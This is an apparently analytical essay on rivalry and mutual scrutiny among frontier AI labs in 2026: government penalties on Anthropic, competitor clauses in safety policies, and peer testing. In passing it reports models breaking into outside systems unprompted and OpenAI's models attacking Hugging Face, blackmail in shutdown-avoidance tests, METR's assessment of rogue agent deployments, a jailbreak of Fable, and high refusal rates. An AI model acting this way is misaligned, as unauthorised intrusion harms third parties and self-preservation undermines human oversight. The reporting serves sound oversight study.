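Two days after Meta's confirmation, Lisa Blunt Rochester, a US senator from Delaware, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Her letter described Meta's incident, together with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, as "an alarming pattern of malicious behavior" (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). She called for federal testing standards, containment rules, and disclosure obligations for all frontier labs.

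The senator gave little weight to the distinctions the companies had drawn. She wrote that "misconfigurations" with testing partners were unacceptable when the stakes were so high. She also described all the models as having gained internet access and planned their attacks without specific direction, although Irregular's tests had left the connection open and told the models to attack something. Anthropic's list of differences might have prevented this spillover, but a senator who wants rules for an entire industry has little use for evidence that one company's failure was milder than another's.

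Her questions to Meta were more precise than her summary. She asked for a time-stamped account of the incident, complete transcripts, a list of the safeguards Meta had removed, and details of any earlier cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access, including why it had not disclosed them. She gave Meta until September 7 to respond. The answers would let outsiders compare Meta's failure with the others far better than Meta's own statement did.

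The letter does not mention Google, which had known about its three break-ins for about a week but had told only the outside parties involved. Google therefore avoided the first round of official criticism by staying silent, while the senator listed Anthropic among the offenders even though it had found and published its own incidents. Officials who want labs to report failures voluntarily may need to give visibly better treatment to a lab that comes forward than to one that waits for a newspaper to call. They could do this without being lenient about the failure, for example by asking the silent labs harder questions.

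It was also awkward for governments to criticize the labs, because AISI had let models onto the internet in its own tests. AISI published an account about a week after the tests ended, faster than Google and in much more detail than Meta. Its disclosure sets a useful standard for the labs, but the tests also show that official testing does not guarantee containment.

In October, an OpenAI executive named Kwon described new monitoring that the company had introduced since a breach involving Medicare, according to a report from the Australian parliament that Willison quotes. The monitoring was meant to let staff stop training immediately if models misused the internet. By then, OpenAI had also paused some of its training and put its largest planned run of one kind on hold.

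Such pauses put a lab at a disadvantage if its competitors keep going. In its August 31 post, Anthropic called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together, and said this would need coordination between companies and governments. The same weakness had turned up in four labs and a government institute within about two months, so the proposal may be sound even though a lab that has just had a failure has an interest in rules that also slow its rivals.

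## Rivals' reactions when the US government penalised Anthropic, 2026

The US government penalised Anthropic twice in 2026, first over a military contract and then over a newly released model. These were government sanctions, whereas the test break-ins were accidents. They show whether labs defend a rival when they could face the same penalty next.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Takes Jab At Anthropic, Says 'It’s Bad For Society'*, the company argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons, and that collecting Americans' public records in bulk violated their civil liberties.

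Anthropic let the Pentagon's deadline pass on February 27. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he was designating the company a "supply chain risk". Quartz (2026) reports that the government had never applied this label to an American company, and that the laws behind it are meant to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries.

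Hegseth also declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, as *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk’* (2026) recounts. That would have cost the company far more than its $200 million Pentagon contract. The formal letter was narrower. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that it covered only the use of Claude directly in Pentagon contracts, and that Anthropic would challenge it in court.

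### Altman's defence and OpenAI's contract

Sam Altman began his own talks with the Pentagon the day after Hegseth met Amodei. The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that he urged officials not to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, because the label would have a chilling effect on their relationship with the technology industry. He was also negotiating a contract for OpenAI and announced it hours after Anthropic's deadline passed.

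In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI opposed Anthropic's designation and said it had asked the government to offer all labs the same terms and to try to settle the dispute with Anthropic. But it also claimed that its own contract had more guardrails than Anthropic's, and that other labs, which it did not name, had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security work.

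| Issue | What Anthropic wanted | What OpenAI accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Any lawful purpose, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes |
| Surveillance of Americans | A written exception for mass surveillance | Compliance with existing law and, from March 2, an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | A written exception for fully autonomous weapons | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires a human to have control |

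OpenAI argued that its technical arrangements made up for the looser wording, because its models would run only in the cloud, under its own safety software, and a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. This is a safeguard if OpenAI keeps control of the software. The weakness is that the Pentagon's own policy helps decide when a human must have control. OpenAI said the contract was tied to current rules, but in the passages it published, only the directive on autonomous weapons has a date that would fix the version. OpenAI added the surveillance ban three days after announcing the deal, which suggests the first wording left room for doubt.

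Altman admitted that OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon "looked opportunistic and sloppy" but said he had wanted to calm the dispute. But Anthropic's refusal put less pressure on the Pentagon once another leading lab was willing to sign.

At a Morgan Stanley conference, Altman said it was "bad for society" when companies abandoned the democratic process, and that governments were supposed to be more powerful than private companies. Many people took this as criticism of Amodei. But Altman also told CNBC that he mostly trusted Anthropic and thought it really cared about safety. He seems to have objected to the punishment while disapproving of the refusal that led to it. These views are compatible because a government can reject a supplier's terms without blacklisting the supplier.

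Amodei was less measured in private about OpenAI, which had defended Anthropic while taking over its business. Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, he wrote a message to staff that later leaked. The Free Press Journal quotes him accusing Altman of "dictator-style praise to Trump" and calling OpenAI's safety messaging "mendacious" and "safety theater". On March 5 he apologised for the tone and said the message did not reflect his "careful or considered views", but he did not say which accusations he withdrew.

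### The employees' brief

Employees of rival labs supported Anthropic with fewer reservations. More than 70 people at OpenAI signed the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided", and Google employees asked their managers to adopt Anthropic's limits on military use.

On March 9, hours after Anthropic sued the government, Google and OpenAI employees filed a legal brief supporting the company. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* reports 37 signatories, including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*, quotes their warning that punishing a leading American AI company would harm the country's "industrial and scientific competitiveness".

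The signatories acted in their personal capacities, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Jeff Dean, Google Chief Scientist, and other AI researchers at Google* (2026) points out, although Gizmodo's headline credited their companies. Google could therefore benefit without taking a position, as rival labs could when their researchers criticised xAI. We found no company statement from Google about the designation.

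### The order that took two models offline

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards meant to keep the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, or a way past the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary about it on June 11. Jassy stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models, but the government acted only against Anthropic.

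Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials. Axios does not name them, so it is unclear whether any were rival labs.

On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using both models. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Officials cited the jailbreak, and one source told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" about it. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes a second concern, that people in China could access Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this in their talks about the order.

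David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration, defended the order. In remarks that thezvi quotes in full, he argued that Anthropic had a responsibility to fix any hole in the safeguards because it had promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon. Cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". The letter had nearly 80 signatories according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and about 100 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*.

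Rival labs were much quieter. Herrera and Nolan wrote on June 18 that Altman had remained "publicly mum". The day before, he had sat beside Trump at the G7 summit in France, with Amodei across the table. No Google statement on the order was found either. Yo Shavit of OpenAI did comment, warning that OpenAI researchers on visas should plan for losing access to the company's internal models. He hoped OpenAI would prevent this.

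### Why Anthropic named GPT-5.5

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that the jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, revealed nothing special. It said that other models, "including OpenAI's GPT-5.5", could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable to do. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" at every frontier lab.

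Anthropic defended the whole industry by asking the government to treat similar models alike and warning that the order could harm every lab. But officials could treat the models alike either by releasing Fable or by restricting GPT-5.5 as well. Anthropic wanted them to release Fable, but it also gave them a reason to examine OpenAI's product more closely.

Anthropic could have left out GPT-5.5's name, since it had already referred to "other publicly-available models" earlier in the statement. Naming the model made the claim easier to check, because a sceptical official could give it the same code. It also made it awkward for OpenAI to help. Confirming the comparison would draw attention to its own model's hacking ability, and denying it would strengthen the case against Anthropic.

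The comparison with GPT-5.5 also covered only what this jailbreak extracted from Fable. GPT-5.5 could match that and still be weaker than Mythos without safeguards. An administration official told Axios that other labs' models were not national security threats because they did not reach Mythos's level. The disagreement was therefore about whether a small hole in the safeguards was a sign of larger ones. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, but that somebody probably would eventually. The government had some reason to worry about that, though Anthropic's admission applied to every lab's safeguards.

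### When the restrictions reached OpenAI

At first OpenAI seemed unaffected. On June 22 it released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber that scored 85.6 percent on a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 83.8 percent for Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) could not establish why OpenAI was free to release it while Anthropic's models stayed blocked.

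Three days later, news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* cites a source who said that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos. There is no sign that Anthropic's remark about GPT-5.5 prompted the request, and officials had already said that any model at Mythos's level would need to go through them.

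OpenAI agreed, then publicly objected to this kind of control, writing that it should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The cybersecurity leaders had argued much the same on Anthropic's behalf. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described its own limits as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI may still have felt pressure to accept them, since The Decoder reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had called Altman to warn him against proceeding without approval from more agencies. However, a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

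By then, customers had reason to worry about every American lab. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics research centre, predicted that users would expect the government to cut off future OpenAI and Google models too. The Chinese company Zhipu launched a model the day after Fable became unavailable and cited the ban as evidence that American models were unreliable. Zhipu's shares rose 33 percent. Some of the customers OpenAI might have expected to win from Anthropic could go to a Chinese supplier instead.

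Google helped in a more practical way. When the government lifted the controls after nearly three weeks, Anthropic announced that it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the companies planned to rate each jailbreak on four criteria. Such a scale would have been useful in June, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious a jailbreak was. It would also protect Google from a similar dispute, and Google could work on it without publicly criticising the order.

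### The open-weights letter

In July, AI companies did unite against a possible government restriction, but Anthropic did not join them. The dispute concerned open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese companies make many of the leading ones, and the White House was reportedly considering a ban on some of them. Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, signed a letter on July 24 urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. OpenAI and Google added their names that weekend.

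The Next Web noted that Anthropic had made much the same argument in June, that restricting a capable model takes it away from people who obey the rules while the capability remains available elsewhere. But unlike a model that a lab sells through its own service, an open-weight model can't be withdrawn once thousands of people have downloaded it. Anthropic could therefore oppose the June order and still decline to sign. It also had a commercial reason to decline, because open-weight models compete with the models it sells access to.

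Amodei published his own position on July 27. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that he opposed a ban but wanted the government to test all models above a certain capability level, open or closed, before release. He wrote that the risk of open models "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

The letter probably exaggerates how far apart the labs are. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* points out that OpenAI and Google also depend on selling closed models, and both were missing from the first list of signatories. Their later decision to sign shows that they were more willing than Anthropic to join the rest of the industry, but it doesn't necessarily mean they disagree with Amodei about testing. The day after his post, Anthropic joined more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other labs in a petition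 asking the government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI.

Not signing still drew criticism. Sacks wrote that the rest of the industry should watch Anthropic "like a hawk". Rivals may be slower to help a lab that stays out of their joint campaigns.

### What kind of threat brings support

OpenAI defended Anthropic more openly when it was less likely to be penalised next, though one might expect the reverse. In February it publicly opposed the Pentagon's label, after agreeing a contract that made a similar label unlikely for itself. In June it was much more exposed, with GPT-5.6 awaiting release, and Altman said nothing in public.

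A hypothetical example shows why this can make sense. Suppose an order like the one Anthropic received would do OpenAI 100 units of harm. A public protest that lowers the chance of such an order by 5 percentage points reduces the expected harm by 5 units. But if the protest also annoys the officials who will review OpenAI's next model, and this raises the chance by 10 points, the expected harm rises by 5 units overall. A private objection that lowers the chance by 3 points and annoys nobody reduces the expected harm by 3 units. Altman may have objected privately in June, as he had in February, so his public silence doesn't prove that he was indifferent.

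Support therefore seems to depend on who can retaliate as well as on who is threatened. The employees who backed Anthropic in March were addressing a court, which had no say over their employers' next models. The companies that signed the July letter were opposing a ban that the government had not yet adopted, and no single signatory stood out. If OpenAI had objected in June, it would have been challenging an order already in force, from an administration that was also reviewing OpenAI's next release.

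OpenAI and the employees opposed the punishment, and Google helped with a technical standard, but OpenAI still took the Pentagon contract on terms that Anthropic had refused. No rival is reported to have delayed a model to pressure the government on Anthropic's behalf. A lab in Anthropic's position can expect rivals to object to a penalty that might later apply to them, but not to give up business to protect the limits it was punished for keeping.

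## Safety policies that loosen when a rival is careless

Some labs' safety policies contain a competitor clause, which lets the lab relax a safeguard if another lab releases a comparable model without one. Criticising a careless rival may then both protect the critic's reputation and give it grounds for being less careful.

### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company must do about them. For example, a model with "High" capability in biology needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

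The competitor clause appeared in the second version, in April 2025. It applies if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if:

- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
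- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it remains more protective than the other developer and shares information to support that claim

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, quoting a summary in which OpenAI said only that it "may adjust" its requirements. The full conditions are stricter. A rumour about a competitor would not meet them, and neither would Grok 4's missing system card, because a lab can test a model without publishing the results. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has confirmed the rival's carelessness and how much extra risk is "meaningful".

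Under a less noticed part of the framework, OpenAI's internal advisory group also considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning dangerous models that other companies have already released, when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. That passage does not repeat the three conditions, so a rival's carelessness could influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its standard.

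A search found no announcement that OpenAI has used the clause. Because the clause requires one, this is some evidence that OpenAI hasn't used it, but it is not evidence either way about the less visible route.

In 2026 OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, described stricter isolation for risky work and monitoring that used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI also said it would revise the framework, but did not mention the competitor clause. According to its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI was still applying the framework on September 1 to Astra, the first model it had rated Critical.

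Google's and Meta's policies also consider what other developers do. The February 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework said that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI's policy, it did not require the company to identify a particular careless rival first. Meta's framework from the same month tested whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe. A model passes that test more easily once a rival has released something equally dangerous. Neither company appears to have announced relaxing a safeguard on these grounds.

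### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic once had a firmer commitment than any of these. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set required safeguards for different levels of model capability. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic removed that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

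Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead provides for regular risk reports, external review and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap". It also makes recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix, "Commitments Related to Competitors", which was still in version 3.4 in July. According to Semafor, a board member wrote that the new approach avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

Competition was central to Anthropic's explanation. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also cited a lack of effective regulation. In the policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic warned that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

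The argument has some force. If a careful lab stops, its customers can buy from a less careful one, which may build the dangerous model anyway. The careful lab then has less money for safety research and less influence over its competitors and the government. Fewer people are left trying to reduce the risk, and most of the risk remains.

But this assumes that the lab is much more careful than whoever would replace it, and that its pause would not persuade anyone else to slow down. A lab with much to gain from continuing is badly placed to judge either assumption. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* quotes Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, on his former employer: "They believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". If every lab believes this about the others, none will stop, even if all would prefer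 to.

Anthropic's reasoning also required less than OpenAI's clause does. Anthropic only had to expect its competitors to continue developing AI, while OpenAI must confirm that a particular developer has been careless and then admit that it is responding.

Yet three days after the new policy took effect, Anthropic kept its limits on military use, even though a rival could take the business. Losing the Pentagon contract probably looked less damaging to Anthropic than an open-ended pause in training, and OpenAI's contract did not make Anthropic's models more dangerous. Competition makes unilateral limits harder to keep, but how much harder depends on the limit.

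### Three labs and two kinds of risk

The argument against competitor clauses is that they make each lab's standard depend on the least careful lab. The amount of harm this does depends on whether the danger comes from a malicious user or from the model itself. OpenAI's framework lists separate safeguards for each.

Suppose that labs A, B and C have equally capable models, and that C has almost no safeguards. Somebody who wants help with a biological weapon can use C's model. As long as that model remains available, strong safeguards at A and B protect the public much less than they otherwise would, so A could truthfully argue that relaxing its own safeguards adds little risk. Fauchart and Cowan described the same weak-link problem for reputation, but here the weakest lab determines how easily an attacker can get help.

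Strong safeguards at A can still be worth keeping, because an attacker may not know that C's model is easier to misuse, or C may fix it next month. OpenAI's clause does not require the company to restore its safeguards once the rival has improved.

The argument is much weaker for a model that breaks into outside systems by itself, because C's carelessness doesn't stop A's model from attacking a hospital.

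Suppose labs A and B have clauses that let them relax their safeguards as long as they stay slightly safer than lab C. The table shows invented probabilities of a serious break-in at each lab this year. The last column combines the three labs' risks in the same way the earlier example combined the risks at nuclear sites.

| Situation | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | At least one break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
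| A and B keep their standards | 1% | 2% | 10% | 12.7% |
| A relaxes | 9% | 2% | 10% | 19.7% |
| A and B both relax | 9% | 9% | 10% | 25.5% |
| C gets worse, and A and B follow | 19% | 19% | 20% | 47.5% |

The total risk doubles by the third row, even though C's conduct does not change until the last. A and B can accurately say in every row that they are safer than C, so a promise to remain "more protective" than a careless rival guarantees very little.

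OpenAI's first condition should prevent most of this, because A's decision alone raises the total risk from 12.7 to 19.7 percent. The clause would be safer still if somebody outside the company made the estimate, because a lab under pressure to release a model could easily treat the risk from a break-in like the risk from a malicious user and conclude that the danger exists anyway.

A competitor clause also changes a lab's incentives to blame a rival. In the earlier payoff example, a lab that blamed a rival risked exposing the same flaw in itself. With the clause, it might answer that it lowered its safeguards because of the rival. A lab that wants to relax a safeguard also has an incentive to find its rival careless, since it loses a justification if the rival improves.

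### The statement against Anthropic

Nine months after Anthropic changed its policy, critics used the change against it. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

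Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the Center's three main charges:

- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, but presents it to investors as a core advantage.
- It weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The charge about the February policy is accurate, but the statement's claim that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is less fair to that change, because the company announced it on its website. The charge about self-improvement concerns a real tension. Twelve days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) said it would be dangerous for any company to let AI build its successors without human intervention and understanding, and called for legal limits to prevent this. A company can sincerely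 want everyone to slow down while it keeps racing because others haven't slowed, but its investors and staff should know that it is doing both.

The signatories disagree about a great deal. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Judea Pearl, the physicist Max Tegmark, who wants much tighter control of AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. The number of signatures had passed 1,000 by November 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

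The names shown on the first day included Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now runs another company, and former employees of OpenAI and Google. No current employees of OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI were listed. Some may have signed later, but rival labs did not use the statement to publicly disown Anthropic. The organisers did have a link to a rival, since Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, was advising xAI in 2025.

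We found no direct reply from Anthropic, but Amodei's essay defends the strategy that the statement attacks. He wrote that Anthropic had made many mistakes but had several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

### Does naming one lab let the others off?

The statement's introduction says that Anthropic "and its rivals" are racing to build superintelligence. It singles out Anthropic because the company "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and benefits from that reputation. This is a reasonable basis for criticism. If customers choose Claude or researchers join Anthropic because they believe the company is safer, they deserve to know when it drops a safety commitment.

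The objection is that the statement sets no standard for the other labs. It condemns Anthropic without mentioning OpenAI's competitor clause or xAI's record. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, signed it, although the models that broke into his company were OpenAI's. A customer who left Anthropic because of the statement might choose a lab that had never promised to pause.

Tegmark's own organisation, the Future of Life Institute, had recently published a broader comparison, the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). It gave failing grades to xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, but not to Anthropic. Its reviewers also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses. An index like this is less dramatic than a statement about one company, but it makes it harder for other companies to treat the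 problem as Anthropic's alone.

Criticising only broken promises can also reward labs that promise little. Suppose a lab gains 10 units of goodwill by making a safety pledge and loses 30 if it breaks the pledge. If it thinks there is a 40 percent chance that competition will force it to break the pledge, its expected loss of 12 exceeds the gain of 10, so it does better to promise nothing. Critics could reduce this problem by also penalising labs that never make the pledge. If those labs lost 5 units, pledging would be the better choice, because it has an expected net loss of only 2.

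Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the signatories, wrote in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) that leaders of AI companies excuse building a technology they consider dangerous by saying they can "race more safely than the competition". He was unsure what such a company should do, but he thought it had a greater duty to change the circumstances that make it race. One could judge any lab by that standard, for example by whether it supports rules that would bind both it and its competitors.

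### A delay without a promise

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, moving the start from November to January. He said the company needed time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that anyone would need to copy it, according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident had prompted the decision, and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei was prepared to extend the delay.

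Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would be risking about half its lead. The delay weakens the claim that competition makes it pointless for one lab to slow down. OpenAI also paused some of its training in August, though it had just had a serious break-in and found that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.

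In February, Anthropic gave up a promise to stop under certain conditions, and its decision to wait in November did not restore that promise. It can end the delay when it is satisfied with its own progress, and nothing obliges it to wait before the following model. This flexibility has some value because a rigid rule can require the wrong safeguard, but outsiders cannot plan around a delay they learn about only after it has started.

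Amodei expects good practice to spread through a "Race to the Top". He described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which Anthropic practices had attracted them, and said those companies almost always became more interested in a practice once a few candidates had mentioned it. This is roughly the reverse of a competitor clause, since one lab's care gives others a reason to be more careful. The evidence is Amodei's own account, and he acknowledges that a race to the bottom is also "very real".

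Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because pretraining is only one part of AI development, and Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. If that research makes the later training run more efficient, Anthropic recovers some of the lost time.

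The group expects a larger effect from another of Amodei's measures. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. The group estimates that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

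These estimates depend on a model of progress that nobody can yet check, and they don't measure whether the delay achieves its stated purpose. Six weeks of security work could prevent theft of the model even if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days. Lifland still considers Anthropic's measures far too small. He thinks making the risk very low would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China.

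In September, after OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their work, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". A competitor clause could support this if it worked in reverse, with each lab promising to wait as long as the others did. But each lab would need a way to check that its rivals had stopped training.

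## How far AI labs examine one another

A lab that promised to slow down if its rivals did would need someone to inspect those rivals. By December 2026, frontier labs were exchanging warnings, two of them had tested each other's models, and some had begun letting outside evaluators into their offices. They had not gone as far as American nuclear utilities, which lend their own staff to inspect one another's plants.

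### Warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what it covers:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats from people who try to steal or tamper with models
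- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, hacking, or acting without human control

A Forum member may use the information it receives only for safety and security. It could test its own models against a jailbreak that worked on a rival's model, but could not use the information to win the rival's customers. The Forum's public descriptions don't include a duty to share any particular failure, or anyone who checks whether members are withholding information.

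By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols with one another, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for questions that could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes. But it didn't say how many warnings members had sent, or give an example of a flaw that one lab had fixed because another reported it. Some vagueness is unavoidable because a published jailbreak helps attackers, but the Forum could still reveal the number of warnings and how quickly members acted on them.

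In May, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguished three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous, usually voluntary, and can go from any party to any other. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after a serious event. Incident response means containing the damage. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face two months later, stopping them was incident response. Notifying a regulator would have been incident reporting, and telling Anthropic what to look for would have been information sharing.

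The Forum wants to keep the three apart because labs that fear a penalty will share less. It argues that telling other labs about a near miss should not automatically oblige a lab to report it to the government. It also wants companies to help define which incidents they must report, and it wants deadlines to leave time for analysis. These recommendations suit its members, who would have fewer reports to file. But Anthropic's experience supports allowing time for analysis, since by September the company had to correct much of what it had written about its break-ins in July. A regulator could ask for a short notice at once and a full report later.

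The break-ins were a hard test of the agreement, because all four labs involved were members and it covers both hacking and models that act autonomously. Members may have exchanged details privately, but as far as is known, the fault came to light through OpenAI's public announcement and a shared contractor, Irregular.

### Testing a rival's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would have blocked the tests. Customers could already use all these models, so neither lab had to show the other its unreleased work.

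Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models in most of its tests. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests. It also found that most of the two companies' models agreed with users too readily, and that models from both sometimes resorted to blackmail in contrived scenarios where doing so could keep them running.

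OpenAI found that Claude followed its developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini on tests of resistance to jailbreaks. Claude refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time when asked factual questions without access to the internet. OpenAI's models refused less often but made more mistakes. OpenAI credited Claude with recognising its own uncertainty, but noted that so many refusals made it less useful.

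Both labs described the other's faults as specific behaviours, and both admitted where the rival did better. OpenAI could respond by improving its models, and it said that GPT-5, released after the tests, already did better on several of these problems. Each lab also knew that the other was about to publish results about it, which discourages exaggeration but could equally encourage two labs to go easy on each other.

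Tests like these show how a model behaves but not how carefully its developer works. Questioning Claude would not have shown OpenAI that a contractor had left Anthropic's tests connected to the internet, or that nobody was watching them live. The labs still seem to have seen some value in such tests, since The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that they came close to another such deal.

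### METR's review of four labs

The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, looks at how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use AI internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and explained how its staff used and monitored AI.

METR examined whether AI agents inside a lab could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not make it highly resistant to the lab's security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become substantially more resistant within months. In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without their developers' knowledge, so METR was right to worry about this kind of problem.

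The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier agreements that made it submit some reports for approval. They did have other ways to influence what the public learned:

- A company could leave without any announcement until it had approved the release of its non-public information.
- It could redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
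- It received a draft a week before publication. METR made minor edits in response.

METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between labs.

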